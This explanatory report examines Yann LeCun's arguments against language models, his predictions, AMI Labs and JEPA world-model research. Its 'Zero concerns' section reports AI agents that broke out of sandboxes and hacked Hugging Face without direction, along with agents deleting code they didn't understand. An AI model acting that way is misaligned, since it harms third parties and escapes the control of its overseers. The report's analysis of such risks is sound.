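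Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tested LeCun's formula, which assumes independent errors, on tasks where one wrong token spoils the answer, such as arithmetic and reversing a list. They sent about 200,000 prompts to three models and found that the formula fitted the results badly. They think that small inaccuracies build up in the part of the network that weighs earlier tokens, and cause a mistake when the total crosses a threshold. Their own formula usually fits much better. If a model reverses half of all 100-item lists correctly, LeCun's formula predicts that it will reverse 71% of 50-item lists and 25% of 200-item lists correctly. Raju and Netrapalli's formula, with a typical setting, predicts 94% and 16%. Models are therefore more reliable on short tasks than LeCun's formula implies, but their accuracy then falls more abruptly as tasks get longer.

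Other researchers have planted mistakes in models' reasoning and found that the models can often recover. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), three small DeepSeek models still reached the right answer to 55–78% of school maths problems, usually without mentioning the mistake. On harder problems, the small model Qwen3-4B openly went back and recovered in 82% of cases.

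However, one error can also make later errors more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that models made more mistakes when their input contained their own earlier mistakes. Larger models had the same weakness, although letting a model reason before answering reduced it. *LEAD* (2026) found that accuracy falls rapidly on long puzzles even when every step is simple. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a review of research on agents that do long tasks, treats self-correction as unsettled. It describes a widely cited finding that models don't reliably improve their reasoning without an outside check, as well as later papers that argue they can under narrower conditions. In one comparison it cites, GPT-3.5 fixed 27% of its own errors and a far more accurate model fixed only 17%, presumably because the errors that remain in a strong model are harder to notice.

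Outside checks may help explain where language models have done best. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) gives a mathematical account of how errors accumulate. In this account, the total error has an upper limit if tokens depend mainly on their neighbours, which Majumdar takes to be typical of code. In free-form writing, where distant passages depend on one another, the error has a minimum it can't fall below. In both cases, a checker that occasionally steps in to repair mistakes reduces the total. Programmers can use tests for this, and mathematicians can use proof-checking software.

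*Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) offers a more optimistic theory, arguing that only 5% to 10% of tokens determine whether a long text stays coherent. If 50 tokens in 1,000 are critical and each has a 1% chance of error, the text stays coherent 61% of the time, compared with 0.004% if every token were critical. But if 5% of tokens are critical at every length, the success rate still declines exponentially, though 20 times more slowly. Avoiding exponential decline requires the number of critical tokens to grow more slowly than the text. Arbuzov and colleagues think it does, but nobody has measured this on a single set of tasks.

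LeCun argued that language models are doomed because long outputs are harder to get right than short ones. The premise is correct, but the conclusion does not follow, because the formula he relied on describes a model that never revisits its earlier output.

### How much a four-year-old has seen

LeCun's comparison between a model and a child is an estimate in bytes. In the Harvard lecture, he assumed that a large language model trains on 10 trillion tokens of two bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. A person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to get through it. A child is awake for about 16,000 hours in the first four years, and LeCun assumed that the two million fibres of the optic nerves each carry ten bytes a second:

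16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 × 10 ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes

That is more than 50 times the model's data. LeCun concluded that training on text alone cannot produce human-level AI.

He has since abandoned the factor of 50. The forum post *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun* checked his figures and found an estimate that the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second, a tenth of what he had assumed. In the NYU slides of September 2025, the child's total had fallen to 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes and the language model's had risen to 0.9 × 10¹⁴, leaving the child about 20% ahead. He still used roughly equal figures in July 2026, at a Paris conference that Dina (2026) covered in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*.

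Bytes are a poor measure of what there is to learn, which makes the equality less striking. Successive moments of vision are nearly identical, so most of the child's 10¹⁴ bytes repeat what came just before. According to Le's (2025) notes, *Model Distillation*, LeCun sees this redundancy as an advantage, because models that learn by predicting one part of the data from another can do so only if the parts have something in common. That is true up to a point, but a child who stared at a blank wall for four years would receive just as many bytes and learn almost nothing from them.

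People born blind are an even harder case for LeCun to explain, because they take in almost none of this visual data yet learn to reason, plan and get around. Their example shows that human-level intelligence doesn't need a huge supply of images, though it doesn't prove that text is enough, since they still have touch and hearing.

Large language models are trained on far more language than a person encounters, though. Even a keen reader has met no more than about 400 million words by the age of 20, whereas LeCun's 10 trillion tokens amount to 7.5 trillion words, nearly 19,000 times as many. LeCun can say that physical experience makes language much easier to learn, while Sutskever would say that people have a better way of learning. The numbers are consistent with both explanations, but only LeCun's is an argument for training on something other than text.

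LeCun doesn't think adding visual data would help language models much, because he doubts that the method behind them works on video. Labs could easily add the data, since by his count people upload 16,000 hours of video to YouTube every 30 minutes.

### Text is discrete and the world is not

A language model can assign a probability to every possible next token because there are only about 100,000 of them, but it couldn't do this for every possible next frame of a film. Even a 64-by-64-pixel image with 256 shades of grey has 256 to the power of 4,096 possible versions, a number nearly 10,000 digits long. A network that has to predict a single frame instead tends to produce a blurry average of all the plausible ones.

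LeCun argues that most of the detail in a video frame isn't worth predicting. *Summary of Yann LeCun's talk at Northeastern* (2023), written by someone who attended, includes his example of a camera panning across a lecture hall. A good model could predict that more people will be sitting in seats, but not what their hairstyles will be. LeCun wants models to ignore such details and predict a more abstract summary of the scene. This is the idea behind JEPA, the design he is now developing at AMI Labs.

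Engineers have found ways around the difficulty, at least for making pictures. An image generator learns to produce one plausible picture rather than list every possible one. LeCun showed images from Emu, Meta's generator, in the same Harvard lecture where he declared that generative architectures "DO NOT work for images". His point was narrower than the slogan suggests. A network might draw a convincing glass falling off a table without having learned anything useful for stopping it.

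In Seoul on 12 October 2026, LeCun used the same contrast to explain the successes of language models. He accepted that they excel at coding and mathematics, and attributed this to the predictable sequences involved. He said that understanding language "turns out to be easy", unlike understanding the real world (Nam, 2026, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*).

Grammar can reasonably be called predictable, but mathematics is an odd fit, since a proof that nobody has found isn't predictable in any ordinary sense. A proof is easy to check, though, and Karpathy had already explained the models' success at coding by how easily code can be checked. If success depends on predictability, language models will remain poor at physical work whatever their developers do, but if it depends on checking, good simulators or cheap robots that can score their own attempts might extend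 the success to physical work too.

### Planning by predicting consequences

LeCun's idea of planning comes from control engineering. A system observes the current state of the world and uses a world model, a learned model of how situations change, to predict where a possible series of actions would lead. It scores the predicted result against its goal and a set of safety rules, and searches for the series with the best score. For a long task, it plans at several levels of detail. In the Harvard lecture, LeCun gave the example of travelling from an office at NYU to Paris. The top-level plan is to get to the airport and catch a plane. Getting to the airport means finding a taxi, which means going down to the street, and so on down to individual muscle movements, which nobody could plan hours ahead.

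LeCun argued that a language model does none of this, because it performs a fixed amount of computation for each token and then commits to one. But a model can write more tokens for harder problems, and today's reasoning models write thousands before they answer, so their total computation isn't fixed. They can also draft a plan, find a fault in it and start again. An ordinary chatbot can describe the upper levels of the trip to Paris quite well, but it has more trouble with the bottom levels, where the plan turns into movement.

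In Seoul, LeCun applied the requirement to software agents too, saying that a system acting "in the real world or the digital world" must be able to predict the consequences of its own actions. But a software agent, unlike a robot carrying a tray of glasses, can often try something and see what happens. When Shopify's Lütke set an agent to work on Liquid, it didn't need to predict which changes would make the program faster, because it could test each one and keep what worked.

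LeCun's argument is strong where mistakes are serious and hard to undo, as when an agent can delete something permanently. Karpathy complained in January 2026 that agents removed code they didn't understand, which is what LeCun would expect from a system that doesn't think through the consequences. But LeCun's argument was much too broad as a claim about everything language models do.

### What he predicted

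In January 2022, LeCun made his clearest claim about what language models could never learn. He told Lex Fridman that if you push a table, the phone lying on it moves too, and that even a future "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn this because nobody bothers to write it down. About a year later, chatbots could say what happens to the phone.

Most of LeCun's other checkable claims come from the lectures already mentioned. He made one, about bigger models, in an October 2023 post and another at Davos in January 2025, during a panel discussion transcribed in the World Economic Forum's *Debating Technology*.

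| Date | Prediction or claim | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | A model trained on text will never learn that objects move with the table they are on | Wrong within about a year |
| May 2023 | In five years nobody "in their right mind" will use autoregressive language models | Due in May 2028, but use has grown enormously |
| October 2023 | Larger models and more data won't fix poor reasoning and planning | Reasoning improved greatly, partly through reinforcement learning, so still disputed |
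| March 2024 | Language models are not good for mathematics | Wrong, as he has accepted |
| March 2024 | They are not good for using tools such as search engines and databases | Wrong, since coding agents run tools all the time |
| March 2024 | They can't approach human-level intelligence | Undecided |
| January 2025 | A new kind of AI architecture will emerge within three to five years | Due between 2028 and 2030 |
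| September 2025 | They can't be made factual or non-toxic, and aren't controllable | Contradicted in part by his own remarks in October 2026 |

The last row needs some explanation. At the Seoul event he also said that developers could fine-tune language models (train them further on selected examples) so that they don't give dangerous answers (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). In the Harvard lecture he had wanted safety "by design, not by fine-tuning", and had presented the lack of control as a basic flaw of these models. He may mean that fine-tuning is good enough for chatbots but not for more capable systems, in which case he overstated the flaw on his Harvard slide.

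The outcome in the October 2023 row depends on what counts as the same kind of model. The note-taker at Northeastern understood LeCun to object specifically to plain token-by-token generation, and wrote that adding a planner or a chain of reasoning could solve the problem. Labs then used RL to train models that reason at length. LeCun can call this the major redesign he had said was necessary, though the new models still write one token after another. He can't easily claim them as support for his argument, however, because in September 2025, when they were already in wide use, his slides told students interested in human-level AI not to work on language models at all.

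In June 2026, LeCun also said that AI labs faced a "big bubble explosion" unless they raised prices (Constantin, 2026, *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble*). He didn't say when this would happen, and a financial crash would reveal little about what the technology can do.

LeCun's predictions have been least accurate about what software can do with symbols and much more accurate about robots. In the Harvard lecture he pointed out that any ten-year-old can learn to clear a dinner table in one go and that no robot could. *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world* (Jo, 2026) reports that he repeated the point in Seoul, contrasting AI that proves theorems with robots that struggle with housework. His other regular example, learning to drive, is now less convincing. Waymo's cars carry passengers without a driver in many cities, though no car can yet drive itself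 anywhere a person can. A teenager needs only about 20 hours of practice, but those hours come after 17 years of learning about the world. The robots' failures also have several possible causes, including clumsy hands and a shortage of training data, so they aren't direct evidence about language models.

### His timeline

LeCun has never doubted that machines will one day surpass people. In the Harvard lecture he said there was no question that they would, and that humanity should welcome it. He is vaguer about when. In March 2024 he told Fridman that human-level AI would take at least a decade and probably much longer. That October he wrote on X that it would take several years if not a decade, but could easily take much longer. He thought the shorter estimate was compatible with what Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was saying. At Davos in January 2025, he expected the new architecture,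 though not human-level AI, within three to five years. By February 2026 he was saying that a machine better than people in every domain might not arrive in his lifetime.

LeCun's timeline may not have changed, although these statements seem to show it shortening in 2024 and lengthening in 2026. Matching people is an easier target than beating them at everything, and he has never put a probability on any of these dates. He has consistently expected little progress towards human-level AI until somebody builds systems that understand the physical world, so his timeline depends on the success of research like his own.

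In July 2026 LeCun posted that no robot was yet as smart as a cat and that "the G in AGI is nonsense", since he regards human intelligence as specialised rather than general. In Seoul the same year, he said that outside mathematics and software, AI was merely replaying knowledge that people had already accumulated. Those are two large exceptions, and software includes much of the work of building AI. If language models are good at programming, they could help researchers find whatever comes after them, which would bring forward his own date for human-level AI. His case against language models as a route to human-level AI doesn't rule this out.

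### "Zero concerns"

LeCun's views on risk follow partly from his low opinion of current systems. He said in Seoul that an AI takeover was science fiction because today's AI isn't smart enough to control humanity. He also thinks progress will come gradually and in different fields at different times, so a superhuman AI could not appear suddenly. He said that developing AI with proper safety standards would be safer than building jet aircraft.

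On 1 October 2026 he told Forlini that he wasn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity and had "zero concerns" about that year's incidents involving rogue agents. In the best known, in July, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone directing them. LeCun called such incidents "totally preventable". The agents were supposed to be in sandboxes, closed environments meant to isolate a program, which he called "leaky and horribly designed". He thought the agents had done exactly what people asked. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, also held OpenAI's management responsible.

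LeCun was much ruder about the people who worry about AI's dangers. He called effective altruism, a philosophical movement whose members have long warned about them, "super toxic", and said its followers inside the labs were paranoid. He described Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as "completely deluded". He thinks it is both destructive and terrible marketing for Amodei and Altman to tell the public that AI could kill everyone.

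Amodei has denied being an effective altruist, and Anthropic says its employees hold diverse views. Concern about AI also extends well beyond that movement. Hinton and Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, are both deeply worried. An OpenAI safety researcher agreed with LeCun that the labs understand cybersecurity poorly, but regarded this as one of the main reasons AI might do great harm. The labs' bad sandboxes are reassuring only if the labs can be relied on to build better ones before the agents become more capable.

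LeCun's account of the hacking also omits safety researchers' main worry, which is that agents may follow their instructions in ways nobody wanted. OpenAI presumably didn't ask its agents to break into another company. If they did so while pursuing some other task, a better sandbox would contain that behaviour without correcting it. LeCun's own theory of planning also seems to give good reason for concern about today's agents, even to someone who thinks they will never be as smart as a cat. He said in Seoul that nobody can be sure a system will act safely if it can't predict the consequences of its actions, and he believes that today's agents can't.

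## World models and the work of AMI Labs

LeCun thinks an agent should predict the consequences of its actions before it acts, and at the end of 2025 he left Meta to build systems that can do this. His method trains a network to predict abstract summaries of video instead of words or pixels. By December 2026, it had enabled robot arms to pick up cups in laboratories that supplied none of the training data, and simulated robots to find their way through mazes. These results are useful in robotics but very far from human-level AI.

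### Leaving Meta

LeCun joined Facebook (now Meta) in 2013 to set up its AI research laboratory, FAIR. He stayed for 12 years, first as the lab's director and then as chief AI scientist. In June 2025, after a disappointing response to its Llama 4 language models, Meta paid about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. It hired Scale's 28-year-old chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run a new division for all its AI work, and LeCun began reporting to him. In October, Meta cut about 600 jobs in the division, including some at FAIR. LeCun announced on 19 November that he would leave at the end of the year to start a company, with Meta as a partner. He had criticised language models for years while working at Meta, so the reorganisation probably influenced the timing of his departure more than his views.

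The new company is Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, or AMI Labs. LeCun is its chair, Alexandre LeBrun its chief executive and Saining Xie its chief science officer, according to *AMI Labs*, a page by Serena, one of its investors. In March 2026, when it was less than three months old, the company raised $1.03 billion in its seed round, which is a start-up's first and normally small investment. Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) reports a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money, which implies that the investors bought about 23% of the company. The investors include NVIDIA, Samsung and Jeff Bezos' investment office.

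In its launch statement, *Real World. Real Intelligence* (2026), AMI Labs acknowledged that generative models had been "astonishingly successful" with language but repeated LeCun's argument that they work badly on data from cameras and other sensors. The company plans to develop its models with firms in fields such as manufacturing, biomedicine and robotics. Its first partner is Nabla, a French company also led by LeBrun, whose software writes up doctors' conversations with patients. According to the Wikipedia article *Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs*, AMI doesn't expect to have a product to sell for about five years, which would mean around 2031.

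AMI has said little about its plans since then. In September, its vice-president for world models, Michael Rabbat, told a conference that the company was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch article. Even Physicl, which supplies data to world-model companies, knew little about how they would use it. Begeek's *World models* (2026) suggests that the companies were keeping quiet so that competitors couldn't copy them.

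AMI's public output is therefore mainly research. In October 2026 its staff and academic colleagues published a paper with code, *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver et al., 2026), which addresses one of the hardest parts of LeCun's plan.

### What LeCun means by a world model

In *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*, 蒋 (2026) traces the idea of a world model to 1943, when the psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that people carry a small model of reality in their heads and use it to try out actions before taking them. LeCun uses the term in much the same way, though he thinks it is becoming a buzzword (O'Brien, 2026, *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'*).

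Others use the term "world model" more broadly. Fei-Fei Li, whose company World Labs generates three-dimensional scenes, includes models that learn how light falls on a surface or how a garden looks from a new angle. A model could do that well without being able to predict what will happen if a robot pushes a flowerpot.

### How JEPA learns

JEPA stands for joint-embedding predictive architecture. An embedding, or encoding, is a list of numbers that a network produces to summarise an image or a piece of video. JEPA learns to predict one encoding from another, and can do so from ordinary video that nobody has labelled. For each clip, training works as follows:

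1. The training program hides part of the clip, such as a patch that covers someone's hand.
2. An encoder turns the visible part into an encoding.
3. A second encoder, which is a slowly changing copy of the first, encodes the complete clip, including the hidden part.
4. A predictor uses the encoding of the visible part, and the position of the gap, to predict the encoding of the hidden part.
5. The program compares the prediction with the actual encoding and adjusts the first encoder and the predictor to reduce the difference.

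Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, used this loss, the number that training tries to reduce:

loss = ‖P(E(x), m) − E′(y)‖₁

Here x is the visible part of the clip, y the complete clip and m the position of the gap. E is the encoder, E′ its slowly changing copy and P the predictor. The bars mean the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists, counting only the hidden patches. If the prediction is (3, 1) and the actual encoding is (2, 1.5), the loss is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5.

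JEPA never compares pixels, so its encoder can reduce the loss by leaving unpredictable details out of its summary. A language model can't do this, because its training data fixes the token it has to predict. JEPA helps to determine its own target, which is useful but also makes it easy to reduce the loss without learning to represent the input well.

### The problem of collapse

If the encoder gives every clip the same encoding, such as a list of zeros, the predictor can predict that encoding every time and achieve a loss of zero without learning anything. Researchers call this collapse. In a milder form, the encodings vary but use only a few of the available dimensions.

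Researchers have found several ways to prevent it:

- Contrastive methods compare unrelated images and penalise the encoder for giving them similar encodings.
- Whitening and related methods make each number in the encoding vary from image to image, and discourage different numbers from carrying the same information.
- V-JEPA 2 blocks training from adjusting the second encoder directly. Its weights are a running average of the first encoder's past weights, so it can't simply move to meet the prediction.
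- Some systems take an encoder that has already learned from other data and freeze it. This rules out collapse, but the system can't use anything that the borrowed encoder ignores.

In *LeJEPA*, Balestriero and LeCun (2025) compared the search for such safeguards to a game of Whac-A-Mole and wanted a single rule with a mathematical justification. Their method, SIGReg, pushes the encodings towards an isotropic Gaussian distribution, a cloud with the same bell-shaped spread in every direction. They proved that, among clouds with the same total spread, this shape minimises certain kinds of error when nobody knows what the encodings will be used for.

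Testing the shape of a cloud in hundreds of dimensions is hard, so SIGReg picks random directions and looks at the cloud's shadow along each. If all the encodings are the same, every shadow is a single spike, which is nothing like a bell curve, so the penalty is large. A theorem guarantees that a cloud has the right shape if all its shadows do. In practice the program checks only a limited number at each step, then picks new directions for the next one. The full loss is

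loss = (1 − λ) × prediction error + λ × SIGReg penalty

where λ sets the balance between the two, and Balestriero and LeCun recommend 0.05. The code is only about 50 lines long, and it worked on some 50 network designs without special adjustments. On ImageNet, a standard test of sorting photographs into 1,000 categories, a simple classifier using the encodings was right 79% of the time. This is good but not a record. Meta's older DINOv2, which needs more safeguards, scored 86.1% in the tests by Assran and colleagues, though with a more flexible classifier.

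A year later, in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, Das and Chaudhari (2026) showed that SIGReg doesn't produce the round cloud, partly because the prediction error works against it. In a true Gaussian cloud, an encoding's length is independent of its direction, but the prediction error makes the two dependent. Das and Chaudhari dropped the independence requirement and matched LeJEPA's accuracy on ImageNet with 4.7 times fewer passes through the data. LeJEPA clearly prevents collapse, but its proof describes an ideal that training doesn't reach, so its success needs another explanation.

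### Planning a robot's movements

A system that only fills gaps in videos can't plan, because it can't predict the effects of its own actions. Researchers therefore train another predictor on recordings of robots, which takes the current encoding and a motor command and predicts the next encoding. To give the robot a task, they show it a photograph of the result they want.

Suppose an arm has to move its gripper next to a cup, and for simplicity an encoding has only two numbers, which happen to be the gripper's distance to the right and its height in centimetres. The current camera image has the encoding (0, 0) and the goal photograph has (20, 10). The program tries out three plans of two moves each, without moving the arm:

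| Plan | First move | Second move | Predicted end state | Distance from goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 right | 10 right | (20, 0) | 0 + 10 = 10 |
| B | 10 up | 12 right | (12, 10) | 8 + 0 = 8 |
| C | 10 right and 4 up | 8 right and 4 up | (18, 8) | 2 + 2 = 4 |

Plan C ends nearest the goal. The program then generates new plans similar to the best ones, scores them, and repeats this several times. The arm makes only the first move of the best plan before the camera takes another picture. If the new encoding is (9, 3) instead of the predicted (10, 4), the program makes a new plan from (9, 3).

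Real encodings are much larger, and their numbers have no labels. V-JEPA 2 encodes each frame as a 16-by-16 grid with 1,408 numbers in each cell, about 360,000 in total. But the procedure is the same. It has an advantage over training a robot for one task at a time, because a new photograph is enough to set a new task.

It works less well when the robot has to move away from the goal first. To put a cup on a shelf, the gripper must go down to get the cup, so halfway through, the picture may look less like the goal than it did at the start.

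### V-JEPA 2 on real robots

LeCun's team at Meta tested this procedure on physical robot arms in 2025. They trained an encoder with about a billion weights on more than a million hours of internet video and a million images. They then froze the encoder and trained a predictor with 300 million weights on less than 62 hours of video from Droid, a public collection of recordings of people operating robot arms. The videos included both failed and successful attempts, and the team gave the model no rewards or descriptions of the tasks.

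They ran the resulting model on robot arms in two labs that didn't appear in Droid, and collected no new training data there. They compared it with Octo, which turns camera images directly into movements and had learned from more than a million robot recordings. In one lab they also tested Cosmos, NVIDIA's video generator, as a world model for planning. Each percentage for a single lab comes from ten attempts.

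| Task | V-JEPA 2, both labs | Octo, both labs | V-JEPA 2, second lab | Cosmos, second lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% | 60% | 0% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Move a held cup | 75% | 15% | not tested | not tested |
| Move a held box | 75% | 70% | not tested | not tested |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% | 80% | 0% |
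| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% | 50% | 0% |

With ten attempts, a measured success rate of 80% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%, so small differences are weak evidence. The gaps on cups are too large and consistent to be chance. But Octo was a fairly weak baseline. It dates from 2024 and has fewer than 100 million weights, whereas V-JEPA 2's encoder alone has about a billion. The team didn't compare V-JEPA 2 with the larger robot models that companies had already built on language models.

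Planning was also much faster with V-JEPA 2 than with Cosmos, taking 16 seconds per action instead of four minutes. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, calls this a 15-fold advantage, but V-JEPA 2 considered ten times as many candidate actions in that time, so it was about 150 times as fast per candidate. Picking up a cup and putting it down again took 18 actions, which still required nearly five minutes of planning.

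The robots' success rates partly reflect human help. For each pick-and-place task, the team divided the job into steps by supplying three photographs, showing the arm holding the object, the object near its destination, and the object in place. The team also tried several camera positions by hand until they found one that worked, because the base of the arm was often out of the camera's view and the model then wrongly predicted which way a command would move the arm.

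Assran and colleagues give another reason for keeping plans short. The model predicts each encoding from its previous prediction, so errors accumulate, and the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. LeCun also criticises language models for accumulating errors. His robots address this problem by observing the world after every move. Coding agents similarly check their work by running tests, which should be an acceptable solution for language models if observation is acceptable for a robot arm.

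### Smaller models and longer plans

In 2026, researchers reduced the computation the method needs and extended it to longer tasks, mostly in simulation. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, combined the prediction error with SIGReg and trained the encoder and predictor together. Its model has 15 million weights and trains on one GPU in a few hours. It planned up to 48 times as fast as a system with a large pretrained encoder, because it used about 200 times fewer tokens per frame.

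LeWorldModel's tasks included pushing a T-shaped block into position and moving a cube with a simulated arm. *UniJEPA* (2026) compares it with three other models of this type. All four have planning success rates between 69% and 76%, with LeWorldModel's the lowest, but the fastest is six times as fast as the slowest. The gains in 2026 were therefore larger in efficiency than in what the robots could do.

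*H-JEPA* is more ambitious because it attempts planning at several levels, which LeCun illustrated with a trip to Paris. Zhang and colleagues stacked several JEPAs, each of which encodes the output of the one below and predicts twice as far ahead per step. The top level roughly plans how to reach the goal. Its predicted states become goals for the level below, and so on down to the motor commands.

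Their clearest result came from a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. A single-level model reached the goal in 18% of attempts. Two levels raised this to 39% and three to 73%, but a fourth reduced it to 63%. The single-level model did badly partly because its encodings included the position of the robot's legs, which changes much faster than the robot's location. The distance between encodings was nearly the same whether the goal was one corridor away or five, so it gave the planner almost no information about which way to move. The higher levels' encodings left out the legs' position but kept the robot's location, and the distances between them increased smoothly along the corridors.

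Zhang and colleagues also tested planning over several timescales and using higher-level encodings separately, and the robot evidently needed both. A single-level planner that measured the distance to the goal with higher-level encodings succeeded at most 31% of the time. A rival system that planned over several timescales but used the same encodings throughout had roughly half H-JEPA's success rate.

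The higher levels became more abstract, dropping detail, only in tasks where some parts of the scene changed at least twice as fast as others. This wasn't the case in the tasks with a block and a cube. In the block task, the three-level model performed poorly even with the most planning time, probably because the recordings were too short to provide enough training data. The benefits were therefore smallest in the simulated tasks most like handling objects.

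The team then trained the model on the Droid recordings, where the room, lighting and objects change from one video to the next. Without an extra safeguard, it failed completely. The background is the easiest thing to predict in such videos, so the encoder kept the background and discarded the robot arm. SIGReg didn't prevent this, because the encodings still varied from room to room and could form a suitable cloud. The team fixed the problem by making the model work out, from each pair of consecutive encodings, which action the robot had taken, which it could do only if it kept track of the arm.

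This failure exposes a weakness in LeCun's main argument for JEPA. He wants models to ignore unpredictable detail, but some of that detail can be important. A child's next move, for example, may be the least predictable thing in a room but the most important for a household robot. Adding actions to the training fixed the problem for a robot's own arm, but it wouldn't obviously help with people's behaviour.

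The averaging that blurs predicted video frames can also affect JEPA. If a glass might fall to the left or the right, the predictor may output a point between the two encodings that matches neither outcome. *From Generation to Simulation* describes a version of JEPA that represents several possible futures, but researchers have tested it only in theory and toy experiments.

After adding the safeguard, Zhang and colleagues found that two levels produced better plans than one on the Droid videos. They measured how closely each plan followed a human operator's path but did not run the plans on a physical robot, which they described as the next step.

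### Other ways to build capable robots

Many robotics companies use vision-language-action models instead. Developers start with a language model that also processes images, then train it on recordings of people operating robots by remote control. The model takes an instruction and a camera image and produces motor commands directly. In April 2025 the American start-up Physical Intelligence showed robots using one such model, π0.5, to tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that weren't in the training data. The robots made many mistakes, but their tasks were much more varied than moving a cup between positions shown in photographs.

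These models learn mainly by copying, so they need many expensive demonstrations, whereas V-JEPA 2 needed only 62 hours of robot video after pretraining. But they act quickly and can follow instructions given in words. They also weaken LeCun's claim that language is a poor starting point for physical skills, since what a language model has learned about kitchens evidently helps a robot work in one.

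Video generators are another kind of world model. They learn from the same cheap video as JEPA, and a person can watch their predictions to see whether they make sense. Cosmos needed four minutes for each action, which seems far too slow for controlling a robot, but developers can instead let a robot practise inside the generated world during training and then switch the generator off. Slow generation then makes training more expensive but doesn't slow down the finished robot. Google DeepMind's Dreamer 4 learned to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft by practising in a generated world rather than in the game itself.

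Researchers are increasingly mixing these approaches. *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026) describes one system that trains a vision-language-action model to also forecast JEPA encodings, and another that feeds encodings from an already trained JEPA into an existing robot model. *LeWAM* (2026) uses one network that can either act directly or use its predictions to choose among several proposed actions. In *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026), a JEPA planner chooses among whole skills the robot has already learned, so it doesn't have to plan every small movement.

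If this trend continues, the best robots may contain both a language model and a JEPA. That outcome could support both LeCun's view that AI needed world models and his critics' view that language models were not a dead end.

### From cups to human-level AI

LeCun forecasts that language models won't reach human-level AI and that systems built around world models can. The experiments bear almost entirely on the second claim. They support it to the extent that they show a model trained mostly on video can plan simple movements in unfamiliar places, which wasn't obvious before.

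But they test only part of his design. In 2022 he proposed a system with six modules, including a world model, a memory and a "configurator" that adjusts the other modules for each task. The robots have a version of the perception module and the world model, plus a very simple measure of success. People do the rest by choosing the goal and photographing it. A single photograph can't show a goal like "cook something for a guest who can't eat nuts", and both Assran and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues suggest linking their models to language so that people can state goals in words.

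There is also little evidence yet of what happens at a much larger scale. Assran and colleagues increased their video collection from two million to 22 million clips, which raised average accuracy on six recognition tests by one percentage point. More than tripling the size of the encoder added another 1.5 points. These gains are worthwhile but not comparable to the new abilities that appeared as language models grew.

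The amount of video also complicates LeCun's comparison with children. V-JEPA 2's training collection contained more than 60 times as many hours of video as a four-year-old has been awake, yet the robot grasped a box in only a quarter of its attempts. LeCun can attribute this to a lack of interaction, since children also touch things and choose what to look at. But then the volume of visual data can't explain the child's advantage.

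The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell raises a more basic doubt. She says that "world model" has come to stand for everything current AI lacks, and that nobody knows whether an internal model of physical reality would produce general intelligence. A robot that understands very well how cups fall might still be unable to write a contract. Language models can write contracts but have a poor grasp of how objects fall, and there is no established reason why either ability should lead to the other.

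LeCun and Balestriero compared the two kinds of model more directly in a study released on 29 October 2026. According to Cadot's *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM* (2026), they argue that a small model with good data forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size. The result is a good argument against judging models by size alone, but it matters for LeCun's forecast only if the better picture lets the small model do things that the large one can't.

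Clearing a dinner table, an example LeCun likes to use, would be a more convincing test. If a robot trained mainly on video could do this in an unfamiliar house, without photographs of the intermediate steps, it would show that his method can handle long and varied physical tasks. He would still need to extend the method to non-physical tasks.

None of this gives a date for human-level AI. AMI's five-year estimate is for a first product, and the company could well have a useful model for factories in 2031 while the larger goal remained decades away. Meanwhile, language models are helping to build the world models that may replace them. For *Skill-JEPA* (2026), researchers came up with the method and designed the experiments themselves, but Anthropic's Claude Code wrote and modified much of the code that trained and tested their world model.

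## Short-timeline forecasts by former lab staff

The short-timeline forecasts depend on AI helping to build its successors, whereas such help is merely useful to people developing world models. Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo both extend a trend to the point where AI can do an AI researcher's job, and expect progress to speed up sharply from there. Aschenbrenner uses the trend in inputs such as computing power, while Kokotajlo's group used the trend in capability, measured by the length of the tasks a model completes. The group moved its forecast dates later during 2025, then much earlier during 2026.

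### Counting orders of magnitude

Aschenbrenner measures progress in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. In June 2024 he estimated that the computing power behind the best models was growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, a factor of 3.2. He estimated that better algorithms added about another half by letting companies get equally good results from less computing power. Together, these gains come to about one order of magnitude a year, which over four years is equivalent to using 10,000 times as much computing power.

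In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, Aschenbrenner (2024) expected growth of three to six orders of magnitude, or a factor of between 1,000 and a million, from GPT-4 to the end of 2027. To translate this into abilities, he looked back at the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4. By his count, growth of 4.5 to six orders of magnitude over that period had taken models from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-school student. Another jump of that size, he reasoned, would produce something like an expert.

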